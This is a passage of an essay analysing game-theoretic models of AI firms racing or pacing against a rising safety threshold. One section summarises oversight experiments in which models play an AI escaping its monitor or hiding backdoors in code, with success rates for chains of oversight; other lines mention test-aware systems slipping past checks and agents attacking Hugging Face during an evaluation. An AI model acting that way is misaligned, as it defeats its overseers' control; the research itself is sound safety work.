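Fudenberg and Koh have some reason to leave step risk out, because everyone in their model knows where the threshold is and a new system brings no surprises. But real developers often learn what a system is like only by building it. Suppose each unit of capability carried a step hazard of 0.02, with g = 1/2 and κ = 0.05 as before. Firms that race for two years and pause for two reach the same capability level as firms that pace for four years, so step risk adds 0.04 to the cumulative hazard for both. The probability of catastrophe rises from 9.5 to 13 percent for the firms that race and from zero to 3.9 percent for the firms that pace. If the steps never became safer, even firms that paced forever would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

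### Protection that never reaches zero

Gan combines both kinds of risk in a single hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is frontier capability, h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which safety research builds up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* use the same formula.

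Each increase in safety knowledge, S, reduces the hazard of every later system by a proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and adding another 0.69 halves it again. In all three papers, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort multiplies later hazards by about 0.36. Three years would reduce them to about 4.5 percent of their original level, but no amount of research brings them to zero.

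A pause can add almost the same cumulative hazard in both models. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05 a year when the firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with one unit of distance, a linear hazard and g = 1/2, the rate falls to zero over two years, adding 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. In Gan's model, step risk stops at once, while state risk continues and shrinks as knowledge grows. If all of the 0.05 is state risk and knowledge grows at the usual rate, an endless pause adds about 0.049, and the hazard rate after two years is still about 0.006 a year.

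The difference shows when development resumes. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can advance along the threshold forever without danger, but in Gan's formula each more capable system may raise the hazard again. Suppose rising capability doubles the unprotected hazard every year and safety research halves it every year. The two cancel out, so the hazard rate stays constant. At 0.01 a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after about 69 years. If safety work does slightly better and the hazard rate falls from that level by 10 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over all time is only about 9 percent. In this version, long-run survival requires safety to gain on capabilities rather than just keep pace with them.

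Gan avoids the question of the very long run by counting hazard only until the takeoff period ends. This assumes that the danger is over by then, for example because a very capable AI system still under control helps to align its successors. If that assumption is wrong, Gan's probabilities cover only the risk during takeoff.

The two formulas look different but are related. Suppose the unprotected state hazard rises by a fixed percentage with each unit of capability, so that h(F) = h₀e^(cF). With protection, it is h₀e^(cF − S), which again depends on a difference between capability and safety. Unlike the other formula, this one has no safe region, because an exponential is never zero, and it isn't concave, because an exponential gets steeper as the difference grows.

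The better formula depends on the safeguard. A threshold suits a system that is almost completely safe because it lacks some ability it would need to cause a catastrophe. Proportional protection suits safeguards that each catch a share of failures. If two independent checks each miss one failure in ten, one in a hundred gets past both. However, a system clever enough to recognise a test may get past several checks for the same reason, so adding more of them would protect much less than if they were independent. Gan also considers cases in which safety knowledge loses part of its value as capability rises.

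A few models use a ratio. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) measures whether oversight is adequate by S/A, where S is people's capacity to align, control and monitor AI, and A is AI capability. The paper states that this is a modelling assumption and does not follow from anything known about alignment. If capability grows from 10 to 100 while oversight grows from 6 to 60, the ratio stays at 0.6, but the difference grows from 4 to 40. Whether oversight appears to have kept up or fallen far behind therefore depends on which measure is used.

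### What oversight experiments can tell us

There have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate a hazard function, but researchers can measure something related by testing how well a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Engels and his colleagues did this with four games, using language models available by early 2025, such as GPT-4o. In each game, one side, called Houdini, tries to defeat oversight, and the overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop Houdini.

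The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about ten games out of eleven. In each game, every model received one score as Guard and another as Houdini. The researchers compared these scores with the models' general scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, to see how much general ability helps in each role.

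In Mafia, five villagers try to find out which player is secretly eliminating them. Models with higher general scores played both roles better, but the villagers gained more than the Mafia player did. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. On most of the question sets, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did no better against the judges. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens. Here too, the monitor improved with general ability, while the escaping AI barely did.

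In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater capability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. The attacker, Houdini, hides a malicious function in a computer program, and the inspector, the Guard, checks the code. Even the best attackers won only about half their games against the weakest inspectors. Stronger attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked, but those working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker attackers.

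Engels and colleagues then used the fitted scores to estimate how a chain of oversight would perform. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of a stronger one still, and every link must hold. They looked for the number of links that gave the best chance of success. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they found:

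| Game | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | overseer | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's success rate levelled off at about 50 percent, which a judge could match by guessing at random.

These results support the idea that danger rises with distance, but suggest that distance alone isn't enough to predict it. The odds at a 400-point gap differed greatly between games. The odds can also change when both sides improve equally. Suppose an attacker gains two points of skill for each point of general ability and an inspector gains one. If both gain 200 points of general ability, the gap between them stays the same, but the inspector's odds of winning fall by about two thirds. Fudenberg and Koh's hazard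 function would give the same danger before and after.

The shape of the Elo formula can be compared with that of φ. An overseer with an 800-point advantage loses the game 1 percent of the time. Its chance of losing is 9 percent with a 400-point advantage, 50 percent when the sides are equal, and 91 percent when it is 400 points behind. The risk rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so it isn't concave while the overseer is still likely to win. But the researchers chose this formula to calculate the scores, and the experiment doesn't independently confirm it.

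Several limitations also make the estimates a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. The researchers ran single rounds of oversight and calculated how often chains of them would succeed by assuming that the rounds don't affect each other. They told the models to deceive, so the games don't measure how often a system would try to deceive on its own. The backdoors were often obvious to humans, and playing an AI that escapes in a story is very different from escaping. The Elo gap is measured between two AI systems, whereas D is measured from the most capable system that people can run safely.

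The probability of losing a game is not a monthly rate either, but Engels and his colleagues suggest one way to get a rate from it. If developers rely on such a chain at regular intervals, and each attempt has the same probability p of failing permanently, then the chance that they are still in control after n attempts is (1 − p)^n. With a 10 percent chance of failure and an attempt every six months, the chance that they have lost control reaches 50 percent after about three years and four months. If developers make an attempt only when they move to a stronger system, the risk is a step risk, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out.

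How large a gap people can handle also depends on the method of oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks with an unreliable AI assistant that they could question in a chat. These people did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than people without help, even though the researchers call this method trivial. A better method could raise X by letting equally capable overseers supervise a stronger system.

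## How competing firms choose their speed when safety's pace is fixed

A firm above the safety threshold risks losing everything, but it may earn more while it survives. In their working paper of 24 September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh calculate when this risk outweighs the extra profit for two firms that can see each other's progress.

### What racing and pacing are worth

Until a catastrophe ends all profits, each firm earns profit at the rate

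exp(αA_own − βA_rival), where α > β > 0.

A small gain in a firm's own capability raises its profit in proportion to α, and the same gain by its rival lowers that profit in proportion to β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only possible reason to slow down is danger. Firms discount the future at rate r, so a dollar earned t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today.

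Suppose two level firms start on the threshold and pace forever. They face no danger, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). After discounting, profit at time t is worth e^(−[r − g(α − β)]t) times current profit. Adding this up over all time gives the value of pacing:

P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)].

The zero in brackets is the distance above safety at the start. If time is measured in years, a value of 4 means the firm's whole future is worth four years of its current profit.

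If both firms race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they earn them only while they survive. With a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold, the value of racing is

R(0) = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

When the hazard rises with distance, the value of racing has no such simple formula. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant rate that would make racing worth the same:

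λ_eff = 1/R(0) − [r − (α − β)].

The effective hazard is a weighted average of the hazard rates that racing firms face over time. Early years get the most weight because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

### Three ranges of danger

Fudenberg and Koh first look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capability levels and the safety threshold, and the firms' plans remain an equilibrium whatever situation they have reached. They compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm always develops at top speed. Under the pacing plan, firms with equal capabilities race up to the threshold and then advance at the same rate as it does. If they are above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting is no longer worthwhile. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and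 the leader chooses when to stop and let it do so.

| Effective hazard | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing P(0) with R(0). A racing firm gains 1 − g more units of capability a year than a pacing firm. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is worth more than pacing if this increase exceeds the effective hazard. The firms then can't sustain a promise to pace forever. A firm that breaks the promise and races faces the same danger as in a joint race, because it sets the frontier, and its rival can be no more capable than in a joint race. Each firm can therefore secure at least R(0) on its own and won't accept a lower payoff.

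At the upper cutoff, the firm's rival will race whatever happens. If the two are level, slowing down alone achieves nothing, because the rival raises the frontier anyway. But a firm that is ahead controls the frontier until its rival catches up. If the leader is on the threshold, it can avoid all danger for a while by pacing, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress costs it the same either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down, even if it has to race again later, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

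The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. With a constant hazard, fiercer rivalry widens this range by lowering its bottom end. When each firm's progress cancels out more of the other's gains, the firms earn less from racing together, so it takes less danger to make pacing worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and a linear hazard that makes the effective hazard 0.9. This lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and racing 1/(2 + 0.9) = 0.345. The paper doesn't give a unit of time. If the unit is a decade, a year of racing raises a firm's profit by 22 percent, and a year of racing by its rival lowers it by about 10 percent. The discount rate is 30 percent a year, the effective hazard is 9 percent, and the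 cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent. Pacing is then worth 4 years of current profit and racing about 3.4.

Each firm would be 16 percent better off if both paced. If they race instead, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent within about six and a half years and 80 percent within ten. Both firms know this, but neither gains by being the only one to change its plan.

A leader's gain from slowing down depends on what its rival does next. Suppose the leader is on the threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival, and paces for two years while the rival catches up. If both then pace, the leader's future is worth 0.370 in the units used in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). If the rival never stops racing and the leader has to race again, it is worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing all along. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis answered "I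 think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that firms would prefer to slow down if their rivals did the same, which matches the preference of firms in the middle range.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. With the same numbers, two equally advanced firms following the pacing plan would stop waiting for safety if they were more than about six and a half years of full-speed work above the threshold. From that point, the pause would take thirteen years and begin at a hazard rate of about 42 percent a year, so they would rather race and collect what profit they can.

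The range where only racing is an equilibrium can include very dangerous technologies. In the example, it extends to an effective hazard of 5 percent a year, which, if constant, would give a 39 percent chance of catastrophe per decade. The cutoffs depend on how fast profits grow, so firms will accept more danger when AI is more lucrative. Suppose a year of racing doubled a firm's profit and a year of racing by its rival cut that profit by 30 percent. At g = 1/2, the cutoffs would be about 17 and 35 percent a year.

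### Faster safety, higher hazard and more patience

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard function and more patient firms each either favour pacing or make no difference. A higher hazard function makes racing worth less. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because the firms don't get as far above the threshold, but it also reduces how much capability they gain by racing instead of pacing. When the hazard function is concave, the reduced capability gain matters at least as much as the reduced danger.

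The table shows the result for a linear hazard, using the example's profits and discount rate, with time measured in years. As before, κ is the hazard rate one unit above the threshold.

| Safety speed g | Only racing if κ is below | Only pacing if κ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Close to 1 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Both cutoffs fall as safety speeds up, but neither falls to zero. As g approaches 1, the danger of racing and the capability gained from it shrink in the same proportion, so the choice between racing and pacing hardly changes. If κ is 0.04, racing is still an equilibrium when safety advances at 99 percent of top speed, although the race would be much less dangerous, with the chance of catastrophe taking about 59 years to reach 50 percent.

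The result is different if the hazard jumps at the threshold. If the hazard rate is 2 percent a year at every distance above the threshold, racing stops being an equilibrium once g passes 0.9, because even a small step over the threshold brings the full hazard and the gain from taking it has become tiny.

The result that faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace can also reverse if the hazard isn't concave. If danger rose with the square of the distance, then near g = 1 the danger of racing would shrink much faster than the extra capability. Racing would again be worth more than pacing, and firms could no longer sustain pacing. Concavity is one of the less plausible assumptions about the hazard, so I would not rely on this result.

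Patience matters when the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. In the example, lowering the discount rate from 30 to 20 percent a year raises the effective hazard from 9 to 11 percent, and pacing becomes an equilibrium without racing also being one. At a discount rate of 70 percent, the effective hazard is 4.7 percent and, of the two, only racing is an equilibrium. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

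### Plans that depend on past behaviour

Real firms remember what their rivals have done, so Fudenberg and Koh also study subgame-perfect equilibria. In these, a firm's speed may depend on the whole history, but each firm must still want to carry out its plan in every situation. Firms can therefore make threats, as long as the threats are credible.

The simplest threat is to race forever if the rival ever stops pacing. It is credible when racing is an equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Koh show that it works for many kinds of profit function, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. But in the main model it can't sustain pacing below the lower cutoff, because a firm can still secure R(0) by racing. The arrangement is also fragile, because both firms would race forever if one mistook a harmless test for a breach.

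When danger is low, firms may have no alternative to racing, even with the help of threats. To prove this, Fudenberg and Koh need the effective hazard to be below the lower cutoff and also need

r + λ_eff > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

With the example's α and β, the right-hand side is 5, or 50 percent a year. Firms with a 30 percent discount rate and an effective hazard below 5 percent are too patient to meet this condition. They still can't pace forever, but the theorem doesn't rule out every other arrangement.

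In one such arrangement, one firm races while the other waits, and then they swap roles. In part of the middle range, both firms can earn more this way than by pacing if profits grow fast enough from a firm's own progress (r + λ < α, with a constant hazard λ). Each accepts its turn to wait because it expects a large, profitable lead later. This cooperation isn't safe, because the firm that races first immediately takes the frontier above the threshold.

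Fudenberg and Koh also prove an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe by any given date, in any equilibrium that starts with both firms on the threshold. The proof requires r > α and g > 1/2. Each firm can secure at least R(0) by racing. It may secure more by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid a catastrophe, and the rival's caution protects them both. If the firms took too much risk, their total profits would be too small to give each what it could secure alone. However, wherever racing is an equilibrium, the limit can't be lower than the probability of a catastrophe when both firms race. It can therefore add new information only above the upper cutoff.

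### Hidden models and the critical lag

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. In another version of the game, a model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it, L years after building it. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race for L years before its rival notices. By then it is (1 − g)L units ahead, and it keeps this lead even if the rival starts racing too.

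With a constant hazard λ, the value of secretly breaking away is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/[k + (1 − g)β], where k = r − α + gβ + λ.

If L is zero, this equals R(0). As L grows, it approaches 1/k, the value of racing against a rival that never notices. In the middle range, pacing can hold only while B(L) is no more than P(0). The critical lag, L*, is the lag at which the two are equal. For the example's profits, discount rate and safety speed, it takes these values:

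| Constant hazard per year | Critical lag L* |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing holds at any lag |

With these numbers, secrecy does little harm unless the hazard is barely high enough for pacing. A six-month lag raises the lower cutoff for the hazard from 5 to about 5.6 percent a year. But if profit growth, rivalry and the discount rate were all five times as high, the same lag would raise it from 25 to about 37 percent. Transparency therefore matters most when a lead of a few months is worth a lot.

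Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. Amodei proposed such evaluators to look for dangerous behaviour, but they could also reassure each firm that its rival isn't secretly racing. That makes pacing possible, but the firms might still race, because joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model, whatever the lag.

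The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is a serious weakness. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, for example. If internal models are dangerous too, a secret race puts both firms at risk from the start. The racing firm would take that into account, but its rival wouldn't know there was anything to respond to.

### If a firm can never restart

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that each develop at top speed until they stop for good. All the danger is step risk, so it ends when the last firm stops. The model has no safety threshold, and waiting doesn't make anything safer.

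If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually becomes high enough, the firms do not race forever in any equilibrium. With the same profit function as before, both stop when the hazard rate reaches α, because the danger of one more step then outweighs the profit it adds. Neither firm has to worry about stopping alone, because its rival can see that it has stopped for good, faces the same comparison, and stops too. In the later model, a firm can always speed up again, so its rival has less reason to treat a slowdown as final.

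But firms may stop very late. Suppose α is 0.2 a year and the hazard rate starts at 0.05 and grows exponentially at a rate of 20 percent a year. The firms stop after 6.9 years, when the hazard rate reaches 0.2. By then the cumulative hazard is 0.75, which means a 53 percent chance that a catastrophe has already happened. Firms that stop permanently also give up any technology that later safety work would have made safe.

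Racing forever can again be an equilibrium when firms learn late that a rival has stopped. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1. If the unit of time is a year, racing forever is an equilibrium when firms take more than fifteen years on average to find out that a rival has stopped. If they find out sooner, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Firms still stop despite delays averaging up to fifteen years only because a hazard of 1 a year is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year.

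Faster news about a rival doesn't always help if firms doubt each other's rationality. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational and will otherwise race forever. In the same example, rational firms can agree to stop on a set date if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. Each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, and faster news means it loses less by waiting. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

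In the later model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. The difference seems to come partly from whether a slowdown is permanent, since a firm that can't restart has more to lose by trusting the wrong rival. Companies that want to build trust gradually should therefore probably prefer slowdowns they can reverse.

### When a shared loss doesn't deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, although safety also improves in his model at a rate that the players can't change. Two players, such as the United States and China, are competing to deploy AGI. If they wait τ years, the chance that it is safe is

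π = 1 − e^(−ℓτ),

where ℓ is a fixed learning rate. At ℓ = 0.2, eight years of research make AGI about 80 percent likely to be safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if all goes well, gains AGI worth V. If it goes badly, both players lose C. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I
- follower: −(1 − π)C

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to lead or follow. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, whatever the size of C. For example, if π is 0.8, I is 10 and C is 1,000, a player prefers leading once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only above 262.5. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so both players rush to deploy AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls the range between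 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". Raising C tenfold makes the region much larger, with the lower limit still at 12.5.

The problem gets worse if each player trusts itself more than its rival. In the example, a player that believes its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 79 percent would rather lead even if AGI were worth nothing. The one-point advantage in safety is worth 10, which covers the cost of deployment. This motive grows with the size of the possible catastrophe.

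The loss cancels because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. If this player doesn't deploy, the other one will, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm level with its rival gains no safety by slowing down while the rival races. But in their model the rival can respond by slowing down too. In the example, a player who was sure that its rival would wait another year would lose 130 by deploying now and nothing by waiting. So Tan's argument explains why players deploy when they expect to be beaten, but it doesn't show that they must expect this.

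Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Sharing the prize would reduce the disadvantage of following, though in the example the follower would need about 49 percent of it to close the suicide region. It would also help to make the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The collateral would have to be twice the loss C, which he concedes is impossible for a global catastrophe, but he expects smaller sums to delay deployment somewhat. He is less optimistic about monitoring on its own. It can make racing less intense while AGI is still far off, but a player that learns its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

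### Limits of the two-firm model

The two-firm setting is a simplification. At least five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are competing in AI, and one racing firm is enough to carry the frontier above the threshold. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for when firms stop extends to more firms, because all the others see when one stops. They don't show the same for pacing, which would require more firms to expect restraint from one another.

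I think the assumption that everybody knows the hazard is more damaging. In the example, the whole middle range lies between 5 and 10 percent a year. Suppose one firm believes the effective hazard is 4 percent and the other believes it is 9 percent. The optimistic firm races whatever its rival does, because it thinks racing is worth more than pacing. The worried firm would pace if its rival did, but because its rival always races, its best reply is to race too. Both firms therefore race, even if the higher estimate is correct.

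The model also assumes that the two firms are equally good at turning capability into profit and that only the leader creates danger. In reality, a firm desperate to catch up may take risks that the leader wouldn't. *Racing to Ruin* shares this limitation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players choose between safe development, which moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and pays more in every round. The player who gets furthest wins a prize but risks a setback that affects no one else. Falling behind led to unsafe choices. Since the setback was private, the game tests how people respond to being behind rather than whether a shared catastrophe restrains them.

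The model leaves out concern for other people's lives, which might lead real firms to pace where the model predicts a race. Governments could also change firms' incentives, for example by fining a firm that exceeds a speed limit.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't pay for more safety research, but they might still race if they could. Tan's preliminary analysis suggests that players who invested different amounts in safety would have different chances of deploying AGI safely, and that the safer player would therefore have a reason to deploy first.

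## What changes when safety progress depends on what developers do

Fudenberg and Koh treat the safety speed, g, as exogenous, which implies both that a single firm can't change it and that the whole industry can't. The first claim can be true when the second is false, just as one wheat farmer can't move the price of wheat although all farmers together can.

### Fixed for one firm, or for all of them

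The case for the first claim is that a single firm contributes only a small part of what raises the threshold. Governments write the laws, universities and rival companies do some of the research, and published results reach everyone. Suppose one firm accounts for a tenth of all safety progress and doubles its effort. If g was 0.5, it would rise to at most 0.55. If all firms together account for half of the progress and double their efforts, g could rise to 0.75.

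The claim is weaker in a model with only two companies, since each is half the industry. It also fails for safety methods that a company keeps to itself, because these let it safely run more capable models without helping its rivals.

Even when a firm can raise the threshold, it may not want to pay to do so. Suppose a research project costs 10 and reduces the expected losses of each of five firms by 4. The project is worth 20 to the five together, but no firm would fund it alone. The firms would then choose to leave g low, and a rule requiring all of them to contribute could raise it.

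The second claim is most plausible for institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that democratic legislation needs time for deliberation, that culture and institutions adjust slowly to new technology, and that faster AI development can't speed these processes up much. If laws and institutions set the lowest of several thresholds, more spending on alignment research doesn't change X. The claim is much harder to defend for technical research, because developers decide how many people and chips to put into it and how good their research tools are.

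### A threshold that rises with capabilities

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing view before criticising it. Like Carlsmith, its supporters expect slower progress in capabilities to slow safety research too, because safety researchers need strong AI both to study and to use in their work.

A small change to Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how much this matters. The change is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Let the threshold rise at the speed

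g₀ + s × (speed of the capability frontier).

The term g₀ is the rate at which the threshold rises without any capability gains, and s is the spillover, the amount by which the threshold rises for each unit of capability gained. With g₀ = 0.1 and s = 0.4, the threshold rises by 0.5 a year while firms race, the same as when g is fixed at 0.5. But when firms pause, it rises by only 0.1 a year, so a pause that starts with capability one unit above the threshold lasts ten years instead of two.

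The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which firms race for two years and then pause, with a linear hazard and κ = 0.05. In every row the threshold rises at 0.5 during the race, so the firms end the race one unit above the threshold.

| g₀ | Spillover s | Fastest safe pace | Length of pause | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 years | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 3.3 years | 12% |
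| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 10 years | 26% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | endless | 100% |

People who observed only the race would see the same thing in all four cases. They could measure how fast safety had advanced, but not how fast it would advance if the firms slowed down. In the last row, all safety progress is a by-product of new capabilities, so a pause leaves the firms above the threshold forever.

The spillover also lowers the speed at which firms can pace. The safe speed a must equal the threshold's speed, g₀ + sa, so a = g₀/(1 − s). With g₀ = 0.1 and s = 0.4, this is one sixth of top speed. If firms measured the threshold rising at 0.5 during the race and then developed at that speed, they would be going at three times the safe speed. The threshold would rise at only 0.3, and after ten years they would be two units above it, with a 39 percent chance that a catastrophe had already happened.

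The earlier result that racing first brings no lasting gain still holds. Firms that race for two years and then pause for ten are at two units of capability when they return to safety, the same level that firms reach by pacing for twelve years.

If s is large enough, the case for slowing down disappears. When g₀ + s is at least 1, firms that start on the threshold can race without ever passing it. When s is above 1, racing is the quickest way back to safety for firms that are already above the threshold. For example, with g₀ = 0.1 and s = 1.2, firms one unit above the threshold return to it in 3.3 years by racing and in ten years by pausing. The chance of catastrophe on the way is 8 percent if they race and 22 percent if they pause. Someone who thinks that racing is the safest course because safety research needs better AI has to believe that each unit of capability makes more than one further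 unit safe.

### Speed or level

The argument that strong AI helps safety research doesn't quite support this formula. During a pause, researchers can still study a strong model and use it in their work. The help therefore comes from the level of capability that developers have reached, rather than from how fast they are raising it.

In a second illustration, the threshold rises at 0.3 + 0.2A units a year, where A is the capability that firms have gained since the start, measured in years of full-speed work. Over a two-year race this rate again averages 0.5, and the firms again end one unit above the threshold. By then the threshold is rising at 0.7 units a year, and it keeps rising at that rate while the firms pause, so the pause lasts 17 months. The probability of catastrophe is 8.8 percent. The same amount of safety progress during the race can thus lead to a pause of 17 months or of ten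 years, depending on what caused that progress.

In this version, racing does bring a lasting gain. Because they used dangerous systems to do safety research, firms that raced are safe at two units of capability after about 3.4 years, while firms that paced from the start need 4.2 years. Racing forever no longer makes catastrophe certain, because the threshold eventually rises faster than the firms can advance and overtakes them after seven years. The probability of catastrophe by then is 25 percent, and pacing is still the only strategy that avoids danger.

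Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main argument about racing and safety research also depends on this distinction. If developers advance twice as fast when they race, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, which leaves researchers only half as long to use it while it is the best available. Researchers therefore make less safety progress at each level of capability, and developers reach each new level with less protection.

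With a fixed g, going slower already raises the threshold more for each unit of capability gained. At g = 0.5, the threshold rises by half a unit per unit of capability at top speed, and by a whole unit at half speed. It also doubles when safety progress depends on the level of capability, because firms going half as fast spend twice as long at each level. But with g₀ = 0.1 and s = 0.4, going half as fast increases the rise per unit of capability only from 0.5 to 0.6, because most of the safety progress comes from the capability advances themselves, and going slower doesn't change how many there are.

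Developers can also affect safety by choosing when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh describe *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, as a dynamic race to implement a risky technology in which waiting allows more learning. Even if researchers in such a model learn at a fixed rate that nobody controls, a player that deploys after four years has twice as much time to learn as one that deploys after two.

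### When racing takes resources from safety

The spillover can also be negative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition pushes companies to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities and fending off rivals, which leaves less for safety. Racing also encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate and accountability, so it may delay safety laws as well as safety research.

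They add that much safety research is about finding out where the danger begins. Such research is of little use to a developer that can't stop once it knows. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a test can show that a firm is above X, but the result makes nobody safer unless the firm slows down.

With g₀ = 0.7 and s = −0.2, the threshold again rises at 0.5 during a race, but it rises at 0.7 during a pause because people return to safety work. A pause that starts one unit above the threshold lasts 17 months, and the probability of catastrophe in the race-then-pause example falls to 8.2 percent. The fastest safe pace is 0.58. Firms that relied on the rate of safety progress they saw during the race would underestimate how much slowing down helps.

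Rivalry can determine how much safety work gets done. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, presents a static model, in which firms decide only once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. The wish to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety. According to Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one of the model's results is that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

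A much simpler contest shows how this can happen. Several firms hold equal parts of the pool, and each divides its part between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. The chance that the winning system is safe equals the share of the whole pool spent on safety, and an unsafe system is worth nothing to anyone. In equilibrium, the share spent on safety, and so the chance of a safe result, is a half with two firms, a third with three and a fifth with five. It falls because a firm that spends more on speed gets the whole gain in its own chance of winning, while the other firms bear part of the added danger. If the real industry resembles this contest, g falls when new companies enter, even if the total amount of money and talent stays the same.

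### What this does to the firms' incentives

Firms can sustain pacing only if it is worth at least as much to them as racing. The table tests the variants on Fudenberg and Koh's example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a linear hazard. As before, the unit of time is a decade and values are in years of current profit. In the first three rows, both firms start on the threshold and a race follows the same path, so racing is worth the same in all three.

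| Speed of the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 + 0.4 × capability speed | 3.45 | 3.53 |
| 0.7 − 0.2 × capability speed | 3.45 | 4.14 |
| 0.3 + 0.2 × capability gained, in years of full-speed work | 4.18 | 4.24 |

When safety progress comes mostly from new capabilities, the advantage of pacing over racing shrinks from 16 percent to about 2 percent because safe development is so slow. The advantage is just as small when safety depends on the level of capability, because racing becomes less dangerous. If racing reduces safety work, pacing becomes 20 percent more valuable than racing.

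The minimum hazard at which firms can sustain pacing moves in the same way. It rises from 5 to 8.3 percent a year with the positive spillover in the second row, and falls to 4.2 percent with the negative spillover in the third. Firms can therefore keep to a safe pace without government intervention most easily when racing harms safety research, and least easily when safety research depends on racing.

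### When developers decide how much safety research to do

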